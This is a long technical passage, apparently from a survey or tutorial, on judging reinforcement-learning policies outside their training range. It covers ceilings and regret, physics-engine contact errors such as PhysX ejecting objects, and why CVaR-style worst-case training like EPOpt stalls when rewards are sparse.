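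The paper's main results table contradicts this. It lists scores of 265.33 for the same standard model on this test and 321.90 for DreamSAC, which scores higher than the supposed upper bound in all eight tests. If 954 is correct, DreamSAC's regret is at least about 630. If 265 is correct, the reference policy can't be used to estimate the regret, because DreamSAC beats it. Physical limits cannot explain a low score in either case, because moving the camera doesn't make the arm weaker or slower. The policy has trouble locating the arm and the target in an unfamiliar image.

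In the walking test, DreamSAC scored 996.50 out of a possible 1,000 under ordinary gravity. With gravity at 1.5 times its usual strength, it scored 499.91 after 500,000 steps of further training there, while the model that trained only for the stronger gravity scored 189.76. DreamSAC's score means that the ceiling under the stronger gravity is at least about 500, so taking 189.76 as the ceiling would wrongly attribute a loss of about 800 points to gravity. The results don't establish that the ceiling is below 1,000, so the stronger gravity may have made all of DreamSAC's drop unavoidable or none of it.

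### Why a failed reference policy proves little

If a reference policy succeeds under a condition, the task is feasible there. If it fails, we know only that one training run didn't find a solution. Even if it fails in all of 1,000 episodes, so that its own success rate is almost certainly below 0.3%, another policy might succeed.

In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) trained a policy for a one-legged hopping robot on floors with friction coefficients between 0.3 and 1.0, and gave it the true coefficient as an input. The policy hopped well only between about 0.6 and 1.0, even though its training range included lower values. The researchers attributed the failure below 0.6 to the difficulty of the task.

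Physics doesn't rule out hopping on those floors. A foot slips when it pushes too far from the vertical, and the largest safe angle is the arctangent of the friction coefficient, which is 31 degrees at 0.6 and 17 degrees at 0.3. A robot that keeps its leg nearly upright and takes small hops could stay within 17 degrees. Its top speed would probably be lower, so some of the loss may be unavoidable. A hand-written script for slow hopping would test feasibility better than more runs of the same training algorithm.

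### What a policy cannot know in time

Some regret comes from not knowing the condition, as Grand-Clément's two-action example showed, and training cannot remove it. This part of the regret, the information gap, is the difference between the ceiling and the return of the best policy that does not receive the parameters. Its size depends on which other conditions that policy has to handle, because preparing for one condition can lower the return in another.

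Xu and colleagues point out that a heavier payload and higher friction can both look like resistance to acceleration. Suppose a cart starts at rest, 12 metres from a wall, and has to stop at the wall as soon as possible without hitting it. Its motor can push or brake with 6 newtons. The cart is either light on a rough floor (1 kg, with 4 newtons of friction) or heavy on a smooth one (3 kg, with no friction). At full push, both carts accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, so their motion is identical. Under full braking, the light cart slows at 10 metres per second squared because friction adds to the braking force, while the heavy one slows at only 2.

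A policy built for the light cart brakes late and arrives after 3.79 seconds. One built for the heavy cart has to start braking halfway and takes 4.90 seconds. A single policy for both carts cannot tell them apart while it pushes. If it always brakes gently enough for the heavy cart, it takes 4.90 seconds with either cart, so its regret with the light cart is 1.11 seconds.

The policy could do much better by braking hard for 0.05 seconds at the halfway point and measuring how quickly the cart slows. The heavy cart needs to brake there anyway, so the test doesn't delay it. With the light cart, the policy can then speed up again and arrive after 3.87 seconds. Missing information therefore accounts for at most 0.08 of the 1.11 seconds, and the remaining 1.03 are due to the policy. If the cart only had to reach the wall and could hit it at any speed, a full push would be best in both cases and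 there would be no information gap.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of missing information more directly. They trained one policy network that takes the physical parameters as inputs, and a second network that estimates those parameters from the last three time steps of motion. They could then run the same policy with true, estimated or deliberately outdated parameters. They tested a hopper on a track where the friction coefficient was 0.9 except between 20 and 30 metres. The hopper did worse when the policy's friction input stayed at 0.9 than when it received the true value. With estimated friction, it did about as well as with the true value, and sometimes better. The policy network was the same in every case, so the drop in performance came from the outdated input alone.

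Yu and colleagues call a policy's score with true parameters an "informal upper bound" for its score with estimated ones. This bound did not hold outside the training range in a task where a cart had to swing up a pole with an extra mass at its tip. The policy trained on poles 0.2 to 0.8 metres long with extra masses of 0.1 to 1.0 kg. When tested on poles 0.8 to 1.4 metres long with masses of 1.0 to 1.9 kg, it did significantly better with estimated parameters than with true ones.

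Yu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have changed during the episode, in effect switching the policy between behaviours it had already learned. The true values may also have hurt performance, because the policy network had never received a length of 1.4 metres as an input. The estimator had been trained on values inside the range, so it probably produced estimates that the policy had learned to handle. In either case, accurate parameters help a policy only if it has learned to use them, so a reference policy that receives the true parameters is useful inside its training range but needs separate training outside it.

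### A stunt that fell from 90% to 17%

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) reports one of the steepest falls in performance in this kind of test. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses, spins through 180 degrees and drives on forwards. It follows a fixed schedule of steering and pedal commands. The two most important thresholds are the reverse speed at which the car starts to turn and the change of heading at which it starts to straighten out. Language-model agents tuned this schedule over 100 simulated trials on dry asphalt, using a score that plays the same role as a reward.

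The controller's reported success rate was 90.11%, but in 1,152 new simulated trials it turned the car to within 10 degrees of the target in only 18.7%. Chandra Shekar and colleagues then added a recoverability rule, which also required the car to have nearly stopped spinning and sliding during the last half-second. This disqualified 20 of the successful trials and lowered the rate to 16.9%. Because the rule accounts for less than 2 points of the drop from 90.11%, they attribute most of it to the test conditions.

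They did not estimate a ceiling, but their results allow a rough one. The trials combined four kinds of weather and four waiting times with twelve settings of the two thresholds, as well as some factors that made no difference. The thresholds belong to the controller, not to the road, so most of the trials tested a schedule that the testers had altered. Six of the twelve settings never succeeded. The best one succeeded in 56.2% of its trials, across all the weathers and waits, so the ceiling for those physical conditions is at least about 56%. (It is the highest of twelve results, so new trials might give a slightly lower figure.)

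The upper bound depends on the waiting time. In a quarter of all trials, the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car on the road. None of these trials succeeded, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. If success is impossible after so short a wait, no policy could succeed in more than 75% of trials. Under default conditions this ceiling lies between 90% and 100%, so the new conditions would account for 15 to 44 of the 73 percentage points lost. The schedule, including the testers' changes to it, would account for the other 29 to 58.

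The short wait may not make success impossible. A controller allowed to wait two seconds longer would face one of the easier conditions, so the answer depends on whether the emergency leaves time to wait. Repeated failure is also weak evidence that the task is impossible. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested a search that starts with the most extreme settings and would need only 631 of the 1,152 trials. For one pair of thresholds, all 36 trials it sampled failed, although 12.5% of all trials for that pair had succeeded.

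Friction explains little of the fall in success rate. In rain, with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the controller succeeded in 22.6% of trials, slightly more than the 20.1% in clear weather with a coefficient of 0.9. In fog, with a coefficient of 0.85, it succeeded in only 4.9%, but the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre began in those trials, so the effect of the fog is unclear.

A friction-based upper bound would be unreliable in this simulator. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, tyres can accelerate a car sideways at no more than about 8.8 metres per second squared, yet the peak in successful trials averaged 17.0. An upper bound has to follow from the equations the simulator solves, which may differ from the laws of physics.

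A test of the learned schedule itself would keep its thresholds fixed and vary only the weather and the wait. Comparing its success rate under each condition with that of the best alternative thresholds for that condition would give a lower bound on its regret without further training.

### An order for the checks

When a policy's score drops outside its training range, it makes sense to do the easiest checks first and to stop once the remaining uncertainty would not change the decision.

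1. Run new episodes under the condition to confirm the fall. Check that the tester changed only the physics and not the policy, and replay some failed episodes with a smaller time step, because an error of the physics engine would spoil every later comparison.
2. Look for an upper bound in the torque limit, the speed cap, the friction and the time limit. If the bound shows that no policy can complete the task, the condition is infeasible and training cannot help. The task then needs a stronger motor or a longer deadline.
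3. Test every policy already at hand under the condition, including other training runs, other algorithms and a simple script. The best score, measured again on new episodes, is the lower bound.
4. Read the logs. If the motors are rarely at their limits, or add little energy when they are, try the methods in the next step before blaming the hardware.
5. If the two bounds are still too far apart, train reference policies for the condition, some starting from the tested policy and some from scratch. For a small machine, use reachability analysis as well. If every reference policy fails and no proof of infeasibility exists, record the condition as undecided.
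6. If a reference policy clearly beats the tested one, train a policy with memory on a wider range that includes the condition, without giving it the parameters. In the example with the heavy load, suppose it scores 43. At least 3 of the tested policy's 5 to 10 points of regret are then avoidable without being given the load. The other 2 to 7 may be an information gap or a sign that the new policy could still improve.
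7. Publish the interval for the ceiling along with the score, and say which policy and which argument produced its two ends.

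## How errors of the physics engine enter the score

An error in the physics engine usually causes about as many failed episodes for a tested policy as for its reference policy, so these failures look like a limit of the task. To find such errors, testers have to examine the simulated motion, which requires knowing roughly how an engine computes it.

### One time step at a time

A physics engine computes the forces at one moment, works out the accelerations, moves everything forward by a short time step, and repeats. Gymnasium's Pendulum treats gravity's torque as constant during each step. If a rod at the speed cap falls from 0.4 to 0.8 radians from upright in one step, the true torque nearly doubles, but the calculation for that step leaves out the increase.

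Such errors can also grow from step to step. Suppose a simple program models the floor as a spring with stiffness k = 100,000 newtons per metre. Every Δt = 4 milliseconds, it updates the speed of a robot's foot and then its position. The computed motion stays bounded only if the mass m of the foot satisfies

m > k Δt² / 4,

which is 0.4 kg here. A 1 kg foot behaves normally, but a 0.3 kg foot bounces higher and higher until the robot falls over. A tester who lowered the mass to 0.3 kg would record a failure that has nothing to do with the policy or with real physics. A floor four times as stiff raises the limit to 1.6 kg, and a time step half as long lowers it to 0.1 kg.

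Most engines use more stable methods, but stiffness still limits the time step. According to *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for the biomechanics engine ArtiSynth, increasing the stiffness or damping of connected deformable parts shortens the longest usable time step.

Acrobot uses a time step of 0.2 seconds and a more accurate integration method, which evaluates the forces four times per step. Without motor torque, its total energy should stay constant. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, measured a relative energy drift of 3.55 × 10⁻³ at this step size. At 0.05 seconds, the drift was 4.19 × 10⁻⁶.

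The energy test was meant to find wrong constants in a simulator's code. The energy formula contains the masses and lengths, so if the code uses a wrong mass, the energy calculated with the correct mass varies during the motion. At the default step size, numerical drift violated energy conservation more than a 30% parameter error did, and the test could not identify an error of any size tried. With a step size of 0.05 seconds, it identified errors as small as 0.1%. At the default step size, an energy test probably could not confirm that the simulator had applied the parameter changes of up to 25% in Packer and colleagues' random version.

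This comparison concerns energy, not returns. A 1% error in a link's length still shifted Acrobot's computed motion by 1.6 radians per second. A policy trained on Acrobot learns with the drift present, so the drift alone doesn't put it at a disadvantage in a test, but the drift can differ between test conditions. Halving a pendulum's length makes it swing about 1.4 times as fast, which affects accuracy as much as making the time step 1.4 times as long. If a method's error grows with the fourth power of the step, that error becomes about four times as large.

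### How engines keep solid bodies apart

Contacts are harder to compute than free motion because forces appear suddenly when two bodies meet. The engine finds pairs of bodies that touch or nearly touch, then computes an impulse for each pair, a sudden change in momentum that stops them from moving into each other. According to DART's *simulation stability*, a documentation page for a robotics engine, this method is sensitive to the step size. When contacts become unstable, the page recommends shortening the step first, then checking masses and inertias.

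The masses of touching bodies affect the simulation error because many engines solve contacts iteratively, correcting one contact at a time and going through the list several times. When a heavy body rests on a light one, a few passes may not be enough to support the weight, and the bodies sink into each other. Algoryx's *Creating stable simulations* lists the mass ratio between interacting bodies as a possible problem, depending on the solver.

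In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme case in which a heavy cube lands on a light one. In PhysX, the cubes overlapped by up to 32 millimetres, and the light cube then shot away at 63 metres per second, almost five times the highest speed that free fall could produce in that scene. In MuJoCo, no cube moved faster than 3.14 metres per second. A test that loads a light tray with increasingly heavy boxes gets closer to this extreme case as the boxes get heavier.

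The engine also has to remove any overlap that remains. PhysX pushes the bodies apart within one step, up to a maximum speed that users can set, while MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps. Zhou and colleagues compared the two by placing a 10-gram can in 300 positions in a basket. In most of these positions, the can overlapped the basket by at least 5 millimetres. PhysX flung the can away in 91% of cases and MuJoCo in 5%. MuJoCo's rate rose to 42% when the researchers set it to correct overlaps faster.

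In PhysX, bodies left overlaps of less than 10 millimetres at a median speed of 0.13 metres per second, and deeper overlaps at 9.4 metres per second. A body moving at 2.5 metres per second travels 10 millimetres in one 4-millisecond step. Faster limbs or stronger motors can therefore produce deep overlaps that never occurred in training, unless the engine detects the contact in advance.

### How SimuGuard traces a failure to the engine

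RoboTwin 2.0, a collection of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, uses the PhysX physics engine. In one episode, LingBot-VA, a large model that predicts future video together with its actions, placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

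Zhou and colleagues built a tool called SimuGuard to find such events, which they call contact artifacts. It records the motor commands, positions, velocities and contacts at every physics step. It looks for an object that has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one step. The object must also travel at least 4 centimetres in the next 240 milliseconds, either flying free for part of that time or colliding violently with its container.

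Some of these motions have ordinary causes. An object that falls from a height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), so SimuGuard keeps an event only if the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast as that. For a 10-centimetre drop, the threshold is 2.1 metres per second. SimuGuard also discards events in which the robot pushed the object indirectly, for example by shoving the basket that holds it.

Five robotics engineers reviewed clips from the can task without knowing their source. They found the motion physically implausible in 37 of 40 clips the detector had flagged and in none of 20 comparison clips. But on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the detector's flags were real artifacts, so people have to check its results there.

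SimuGuard then replays the episode exactly by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and applying the recorded motor commands from the first physics step. It can't start in the middle because PhysX does not exactly restore a saved state once bodies touch. The researchers replayed 96 failed RoboTwin episodes in a fresh process, and all of them matched the recordings to the last bit.

SimuGuard can then rerun the episode, changing one setting 0.1 seconds before the artifact. Everything before the change is identical, so any later difference must come from the change. On the can task, 21 of LingBot-VA's failures contained an artifact. When the researchers limited the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies to 1 metre per second, 18 of the 21 became successes. Increasing the number of solver iterations turned only 12 into successes, and the can still moved much faster than it did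 with the speed limit.

PhysX launched the can because it calculated that the can was 27.5 millimetres inside the basket wall, when the two shapes were actually 21 millimetres apart. The collision code in version 5.3.1 discards triangles whose area is below a fixed threshold, and even a right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres is too small. The search for the closest points then stops early, and the engine measures the distance to the wrong side of the wall.

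This threshold does not scale with the size of the objects. The code compares it with the square of twice the triangle's area, which becomes 16 times smaller when an object shrinks to half its length. A test that varies object size could therefore produce more false contacts with small objects, though Zhou and colleagues did not run such a test.

### Four estimates of the true success rate

On five RoboTwin tasks that involve baskets or bowls, LingBot-VA failed in 44 of 260 episodes, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. RoboTwin's scripted expert, which knows the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. The benchmark runs the expert first and skips any starting scene where it fails. On the can task, it skipped 22 scenes, and in 16 of them the expert's failure contained an ejection. With the separation limit, the expert succeeded in 13 of those 16. Most of the expert's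 failures there came from the engine rather than from the difficulty of the task, so the engine also influenced which scenes the policy was tested on.

An artifact does not always cause a failure, because an ejected can may land back in the basket. LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of the 260 episodes, and 19 of those successes contained an artifact. In an engine that never ejects objects, the success rate would be (216 − 19) / 260, or 75.8%, if all 59 episodes with an artifact had failed, and 98.5% if they had all succeeded. These bounds assume that no other episode would change, which is false wherever the detector misses an artifact.

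Zhou and colleagues calculate four scores, each of which needs a further assumption.

| Score | LingBot-VA | HyVLA | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 83.1% | 90.0% | Every failure after an ejection is the policy's fault |
| Replay with a brief separation limit | 87.3% | 91.0% | The policy would have sent the same commands if the object had stayed in place |
| Episodes with artifacts excluded | 98.0% | 95.6% | The excluded episodes were as hard as the others |
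| New episodes with the limit always on | 87.1% | 78.4% | The limit changes nothing that the task needs |

HyVLA, the second policy, also controls the robot from images and instructions. It scores higher than the first policy on the reported rate but lower when episodes with artifacts are excluded.

Repairing the engine gives a more direct estimate. The researchers changed only the faulty threshold, to the value used in later PhysX versions, and ran new episodes. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 of 100 in the original engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. The two sets of episodes shared 83 starting scenes. The policy succeeded only in the repaired engine in 8 of these scenes, and only in the original in 2. If the repair made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so this result alone is modest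 evidence of a better success rate. HyVLA's larger sample gives stronger evidence, with 290 successes in 300 episodes after the repair, compared with 269 before. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's successes hardly changed, from 721 of 780 before the repair to 719 after.

Zhou and colleagues use the replay score as their main estimate when no repaired engine is available, but it was probably too low here. With the five tasks weighted equally, as in the new episodes, the replay score would be about 89%, well below the 98% in the repaired engine. Replay repeats the recorded commands, so the policy can't adjust to a can that now stays in the basket. Of the 19 successes with an artifact, 10 became failures on replay.

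The researchers also report that the repaired engine ranked five models in the same order as tests on a real robot, while the original engine put HyVLA first instead of fourth. That agreement is fragile because HyVLA scored 94 of 100 in the ranking but 196 of 200 in further episodes in the repaired engine. Its combined rate of 96.7% would move it above the third-ranked model, which scored 95 of 100.

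### A separation limit that changes the task

Limiting the speed at which the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart looks like an easy repair, because it needs only one setting. Unlike the speed caps in Pendulum and MountainCar, this limit doesn't apply to any other motion. It helped on the tasks with cans and bowls. In new episodes with the limit always on, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 74.4% to 90.0% on the can task and was 100% on bowl stacking.

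On Place Object Basket, however, LingBot-VA succeeded in 10 of 20 episodes (50.0%) with the limit, compared with a reported 35 of 40 (87.5%). The reported episodes used partly different starting scenes, but on the same scenes without the limit, LingBot-VA had succeeded in 18 of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% rate runs from about 30% to 70%, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, because HyVLA fell on the same task from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22.

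Zhou and colleagues conclude that the permanent limit changes the task, but they don't explain how. Perhaps it also weakens useful contacts, such as those between the robot's fingers and the object they hold. A brief limit seems harmless, since no outcome changed when they applied it to one object for 0.3 seconds around the first grasp in 133 episodes without artifacts.

A tester who used the permanent limit to correct a robustness test would have replaced one engine error with another. The control episodes matter because a repair should not change episodes that had nothing wrong with them.

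### When a heavier can looks easier

Zhou and colleagues ran the policies under RoboTwin's default physics and changed masses only to study the artifacts, so they did not test parameter extrapolation. But one of the mass changes shows how an engine error could distort a test outside the training range.

In new episodes, LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 74.4% (67 of 90) with a 10-gram can to 95.6% (86 of 90) with a 100-gram can. Errors in the physics engine probably explain most of this difference, since 21 of the 23 failures with the light can contained an artifact, and the policy succeeded in all 20 episodes with the same can in the repaired engine. The two success rates are therefore not good evidence that the policy copes well with a tenfold change in mass, or that heavy cans are easier to handle.

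In the experiment without a robot, PhysX ejected the heavier can in 90% of positions, almost as often as the light one. The heavier can travelled only about half as far, with a median distance of 73 centimetres instead of 155, so it may land back in the basket more often. Most of the apparent effect of mass on the policy therefore probably comes from what happens to the can after the engine's error.

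### A swimming policy outside the fitted range

Engine errors can also raise a score, because training rewards any motion that works in the simulator. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (Maloney, Ramchandani et al., 2026) trained policies for a soft robotic fish with one motor. Its simulator computes the force of the water from the fish's current velocity and ignores the swirling wake from earlier strokes. Tail speed is proportional to A × 2πf, where A is the stroke size and f is the frequency, and thrust grows with the square of that speed. A stroke of 20 degrees at 1 hertz therefore produces the same thrust in the simulator as a flutter of 2 degrees at 10 hertz.

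The researchers fitted the water model to measured swimming between 1 and 4 hertz. A policy that controlled the motor directly settled on a small, fast flutter, with only 44% of the power in its tail velocity below 4 hertz. Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the policy made smaller strokes at a higher frequency. The researchers then let the policy choose the shape and frequency of a rhythmic stroke, with a hard ceiling on the frequency. This raised the share below 4 hertz to 97%.

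The policy with the ceiling worked on the real fish without further training. It came within 5 centimetres of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials and within 20 centimetres in 13. Maloney and colleagues never ran the unconstrained policy on the real fish, so nobody knows whether its flutter would have failed there. The policies they compared in simulation also trained with different water and motor models. The study shows a policy moving into a region where nobody had checked the simulator, but it doesn't measure how much worse the policy would perform on the real fish as a result.

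A policy that flutters can leave the region where the simulator was fitted, even when every physical parameter stays inside the training range. If the simulator overestimates the thrust from fluttering, a reference policy that flutters would also set the ceiling too high, and a policy that swims realistically would appear to have regret. Testers should therefore record the speeds and frequencies a policy uses, as well as the masses and frictions they set.

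### What a check outside the training range needs

The simplest check is to repeat the test condition with a time step half as long, and then a quarter as long. The policy must still choose actions at the same times, so an action that lasted 25 physics steps should last 50 and then 100. Rewards should still be counted once per action, because counting them at every physics step would roughly double the return each time the step is halved. If the mean return keeps changing as the step shrinks, the original score includes a numerical error. The default condition needs the same check, to show whether the error grew with the change in physics.

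Single episodes are poor evidence in this comparison, and mean returns over many episodes are more reliable. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared software releases on a double pendulum with identical physics. The results differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after the first step, but the difference grew tenfold every 32 steps until it was as large as the motion.

Shorter time steps don't fix every error. A collision routine that reports a false overlap may report it at any step size. The typical overlap in the can task is 21.5 millimetres deep. If the engine removes it within one step, it must separate the objects at 5.4 metres per second with a 4-millisecond step and at 10.8 metres per second with a 2-millisecond step, so the shorter step could make the ejection more violent.

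A second engine helps with such cases, provided both use the same shapes, masses and motor limits. A policy trained in one engine may do worse in another even under default physics, so the useful comparison is how far the score falls within each engine. Suppose a heavier load lowers the success rate from 90% to 40% in the first engine and from 80% to 70% in the second. The falls differ by 40 points, which is a reason to inspect the contacts in both. The second engine can also be wrong. In one episode, MuJoCo reported a mug 243 millimetres inside part of a microwave, while its own distance calculation gave 1.4 millimetres.

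The comparison should cover whole episodes. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside neural networks that predict a robot's motion, then tested the policies in a separate MuJoCo model. Singh also trained 18 copies of one network further on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed.

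Energy accounting can find errors without a second engine. Over one time step, a machine with motors and joint friction should satisfy

change in energy = Δt × (motor power − friction loss).

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael note that the energy transferred during a step is estimated far more accurately from the average of the power at its start and end than from the power at the start alone. Any speed cap needs its own entry in the energy balance because it removes energy by design. The imbalance that remains under default physics is the normal drift, and a much larger imbalance under the test condition suggests an engine error.

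Their method does not cover walking robots, whose feet repeatedly strike the ground, but a weaker check still works for them. A fixed floor cannot supply energy, so a robot's total energy should never rise by more than the work its motors do, apart from the small amount that a soft contact stores and returns. The can in RoboTwin would have failed this check immediately, because it gained 2.4 joules, enough to lift 10 grams by about 25 metres, while nothing was driving it.

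If any of these checks changes the score, the reference policy also needs retesting, with the same time step or in the same repaired engine. Otherwise, the return and the ceiling used to calculate the regret would come from different versions of the physics.

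## Why worst-case training can stall when rewards are sparse

Worst-case training updates a policy on the episodes where it scored lowest. With a sparse reward, those episodes can all have the same return, and a training algorithm learns nothing from comparing equal returns. The policy then stops improving, even if half of its episodes already succeed.

### Training on the worst tenth

EPOpt, the worst-case method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, repeats four steps:

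1. Draw N conditions from the training range, for example 100.
2. Run one episode of the current policy under each condition.
3. Find the return that a fraction α of the episodes do not exceed, and keep only the episodes at or below it. With α = 10%, these are the ten lowest-scoring episodes, or more if there are ties.
4. Update the policy on the kept episodes with an ordinary training algorithm.

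Rajeswaran and colleagues write the kept fraction as ε, which corresponds to α in CVaR. For step 4, they use a policy-gradient method, which makes the actions in high-return episodes more likely and those in low-return episodes less likely.

EPOpt reports that learning became unstable when training used only a small fraction of episodes, the worst-performing ones, from the start. The paper suggests that updates that mostly penalize poor episodes restrict the exploration a policy needs to find good ones. The method therefore uses all episodes for the first iterations, then switches to the worst fraction.

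### When every kept episode has the same return

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the standard policy gradient for CVaR. Leaving out a correction for unusual sampling, it is

gradient = (1 / αN) × the sum over kept episodes of (Gᵢ − q) ∇ log π(episode i).

Here Gᵢ is the return of episode i, and q is the threshold, the highest return among the kept episodes, so every weight Gᵢ − q is negative or zero. The last factor is the direction in which the policy's parameters have to move to make the actions of episode i more likely. The update therefore makes the actions of kept episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return is below q.

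If the car reaches the hilltop in 50 of 100 MountainCar episodes, the other 50 return −200. The threshold is then −200, and every kept episode has a weight of −200 − (−200) = 0. The 50 successes lie above the threshold and do not enter the sum, so the gradient is zero.

A success enters the kept set only if fewer than ten episodes fail, so at least 91 must succeed. If episodes succeed independently, the chance of this depends on the policy's success rate as follows.

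| Success rate | Chance that a success enters the kept set |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 80% | 0.002 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.97 |

Suppose 91 of 100 episodes succeed and the slowest success returns −190. The threshold is then −190, and each of the nine failures has a weight of −10, so the update makes the actions in those episodes less likely. Worst-case training can therefore raise a policy's success rate from 95% to 99%, but a policy that succeeds 50% of the time has almost no chance of starting to improve.

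Practical algorithms use a slightly different weight. Rajeswaran and colleagues subtract a prediction of the remaining reward. They fit this prediction only to the kept episodes, and it depends partly on the time step. In a failed MountainCar episode, the remaining reward after t steps is always −(200 − t), so the prediction would be nearly perfect and the update close to zero. A2C and PPO predict the remaining reward with a network. If that network receives the car's position and speed but not the time, its errors make the update nonzero. The update still contains little information about reaching the hilltop, because the car never got there in any kept episode.

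### Blindness to success

Greenberg and colleagues call this problem "blindness to success". They say that a policy has a β-tail barrier if the worst fraction β of its returns are all equal. The MountainCar policy that fails half the time has a barrier of β = 50%. If the barrier is wider than the kept fraction α, the chance that any of the next n updates includes a return above the barrier is at most

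n e^(−2N(β − α)²).

In a single batch, a fraction 1 − β of the episodes lie above the barrier on average, but the gradient can be nonzero only if that fraction reaches at least 1 − α. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sample average strays far from its expected value, bounds the chance of this by e^(−2N(β − α)²). Otherwise the gradient is zero and the policy stays the same, so the next batch has the same odds. Adding up the chances over n updates gives the factor n.

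In an example from Greenberg and colleagues, a quarter of the returns are equal and training keeps the worst 5% of 400 episodes. The chance of escape in a million updates is then below 10⁻⁷. Larger batches make escape even less likely. For a policy with an 80% success rate and α = 10%, the upper bound on the chance of escape in one update falls from 0.14 with 100 episodes to 2 × 10⁻⁹ with 1,000, because the share of failures in a larger batch stays closer to 20%.

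The theorem assumes that a zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps moving the policy in the direction of earlier updates for a while after the gradient reaches zero. Greenberg and colleagues found that this movement did not free the policy in their experiment, and they note that those earlier updates had pushed it into the barrier.

The experiment uses a maze with a short path and a long path to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step deducts 1 point, up to a total deduction of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path imposes a random toll that averages 32 points. The expected toll is therefore 6.4 points, which is less than the deduction for the long path's extra steps. The short path has the better average as a result, but the long path has the better CVaR at α = 5%.

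| Training method | Mean return | CVaR at 5% | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient on the average | 4 | −63 | Takes the short path |
| Policy gradient on CVaR | −32 | −32 | Avoids the guard and never reaches the goal |
| Method of Greenberg and colleagues | 2 | −7 | Takes the long path |

CVaR training first taught the policy to avoid the short path. The share of episodes that took the long path rose from about 10% to as much as 50%, but none of their returns was ever among the 20 lowest of the 400 in a batch. After about ten updates, the 20 lowest returns in most batches were all −32. Training had therefore improved CVaR before it stalled, since −32 is better than −63.

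The problem also occurs with methods other than policy gradients. Greenberg and colleagues tried a method that learns the whole distribution of returns for each action and picks actions by their CVaR. When they used this rule in both training and testing, the policy again ended with a mean and a CVaR of −32.

### A gradual change and harder conditions

The CeSoR method makes two changes to CVaR training. The first lowers the kept fraction linearly from 100% to the target over the first 80% of training. In the maze, with 250 updates and a target of 5%, the fraction is 52.5% at update 100 and reaches 5% at update 200.

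The second change is a sampler that learns which conditions produce low returns. After each batch, it shifts the distribution of conditions towards those in roughly the worst fifth of episodes. In the maze, it raises the guard's probability and the toll. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution, in case the difficult conditions change as the policy learns. Each episode is also weighted to correct for the change in how often its condition is drawn, so CVaR still refers to the original distribution.

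Greenberg and colleagues tested each change alone. With only the sampler, the policy stalled as before. With only the gradual schedule, the long-path episodes reached the update, but the policy learned the short path because early training resembled training on the average. By the time the kept fraction was small enough to penalize the short path, the policy no longer took the long one. Starting from a policy trained on the average failed for a similar reason. The policy learned the long path only with both changes together.

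With a sparse reward, the policy must improve fast enough to keep up with the gradual schedule, because the gradient is zero whenever the share of failures reaches the fraction of episodes currently kept. Under the maze's schedule, a policy would need a success rate above 47.5% at update 100, above 76% at update 160 and above 95% from update 200 on. EPOpt switches abruptly to α = 10%, so the policy needs a success rate of about 90% at the switch. Greenberg and colleagues describe their schedule as a heuristic and leave one that adapts to the policy's progress for future work.

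### EPOpt on six tasks

Packer and colleagues combined EPOpt with A2C and PPO. They trained for 15,000 episodes, using all of the first 10,000 and then only the worst tenth of each batch of 100. The table shows the percentage success rates of PPO policies without memory, trained with and without EPOpt.

| Task | Actions | Reward | Interpolation: PPO | With EPOpt | Extrapolation: PPO | With EPOpt |
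|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Discrete | Dense | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| MountainCar | Discrete | Sparse | 84.1 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Acrobot | Discrete | Sparse | 72.8 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| Pendulum | Continuous | Dense | 31.8 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Continuous | Dense | 95.0 | 99.3 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | Continuous | Dense | 39.7 | 80.8 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
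| Average | | | 70.6 | 85.2 | 48.4 | 59.3 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that EPOpt helped on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper and hurt on the other three tasks. But two of those three were close to ties, with EPOpt scoring slightly higher than PPO on MountainCar inside the range and on Acrobot outside it. EPOpt's average gain outside the range falls from 10.9 points to 2.1 without Pendulum, which plain PPO never learned at the default values.

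The researchers infer that EPOpt works only with continuous actions, such as a torque of any size up to a limit. Sparse rewards could also explain most of the pattern, because both tasks with sparse rewards have discrete actions. CartPole is the only task that separates the two explanations. Its actions are discrete, but a pole that stays up longer always earns more, so failed episodes have different returns. EPOpt lowered the extrapolation score on CartPole by 12.6 points, which supports the researchers' explanation. This evidence is weak, though, because the five runs of each method varied so much that the standard error of the difference is about 8 points.

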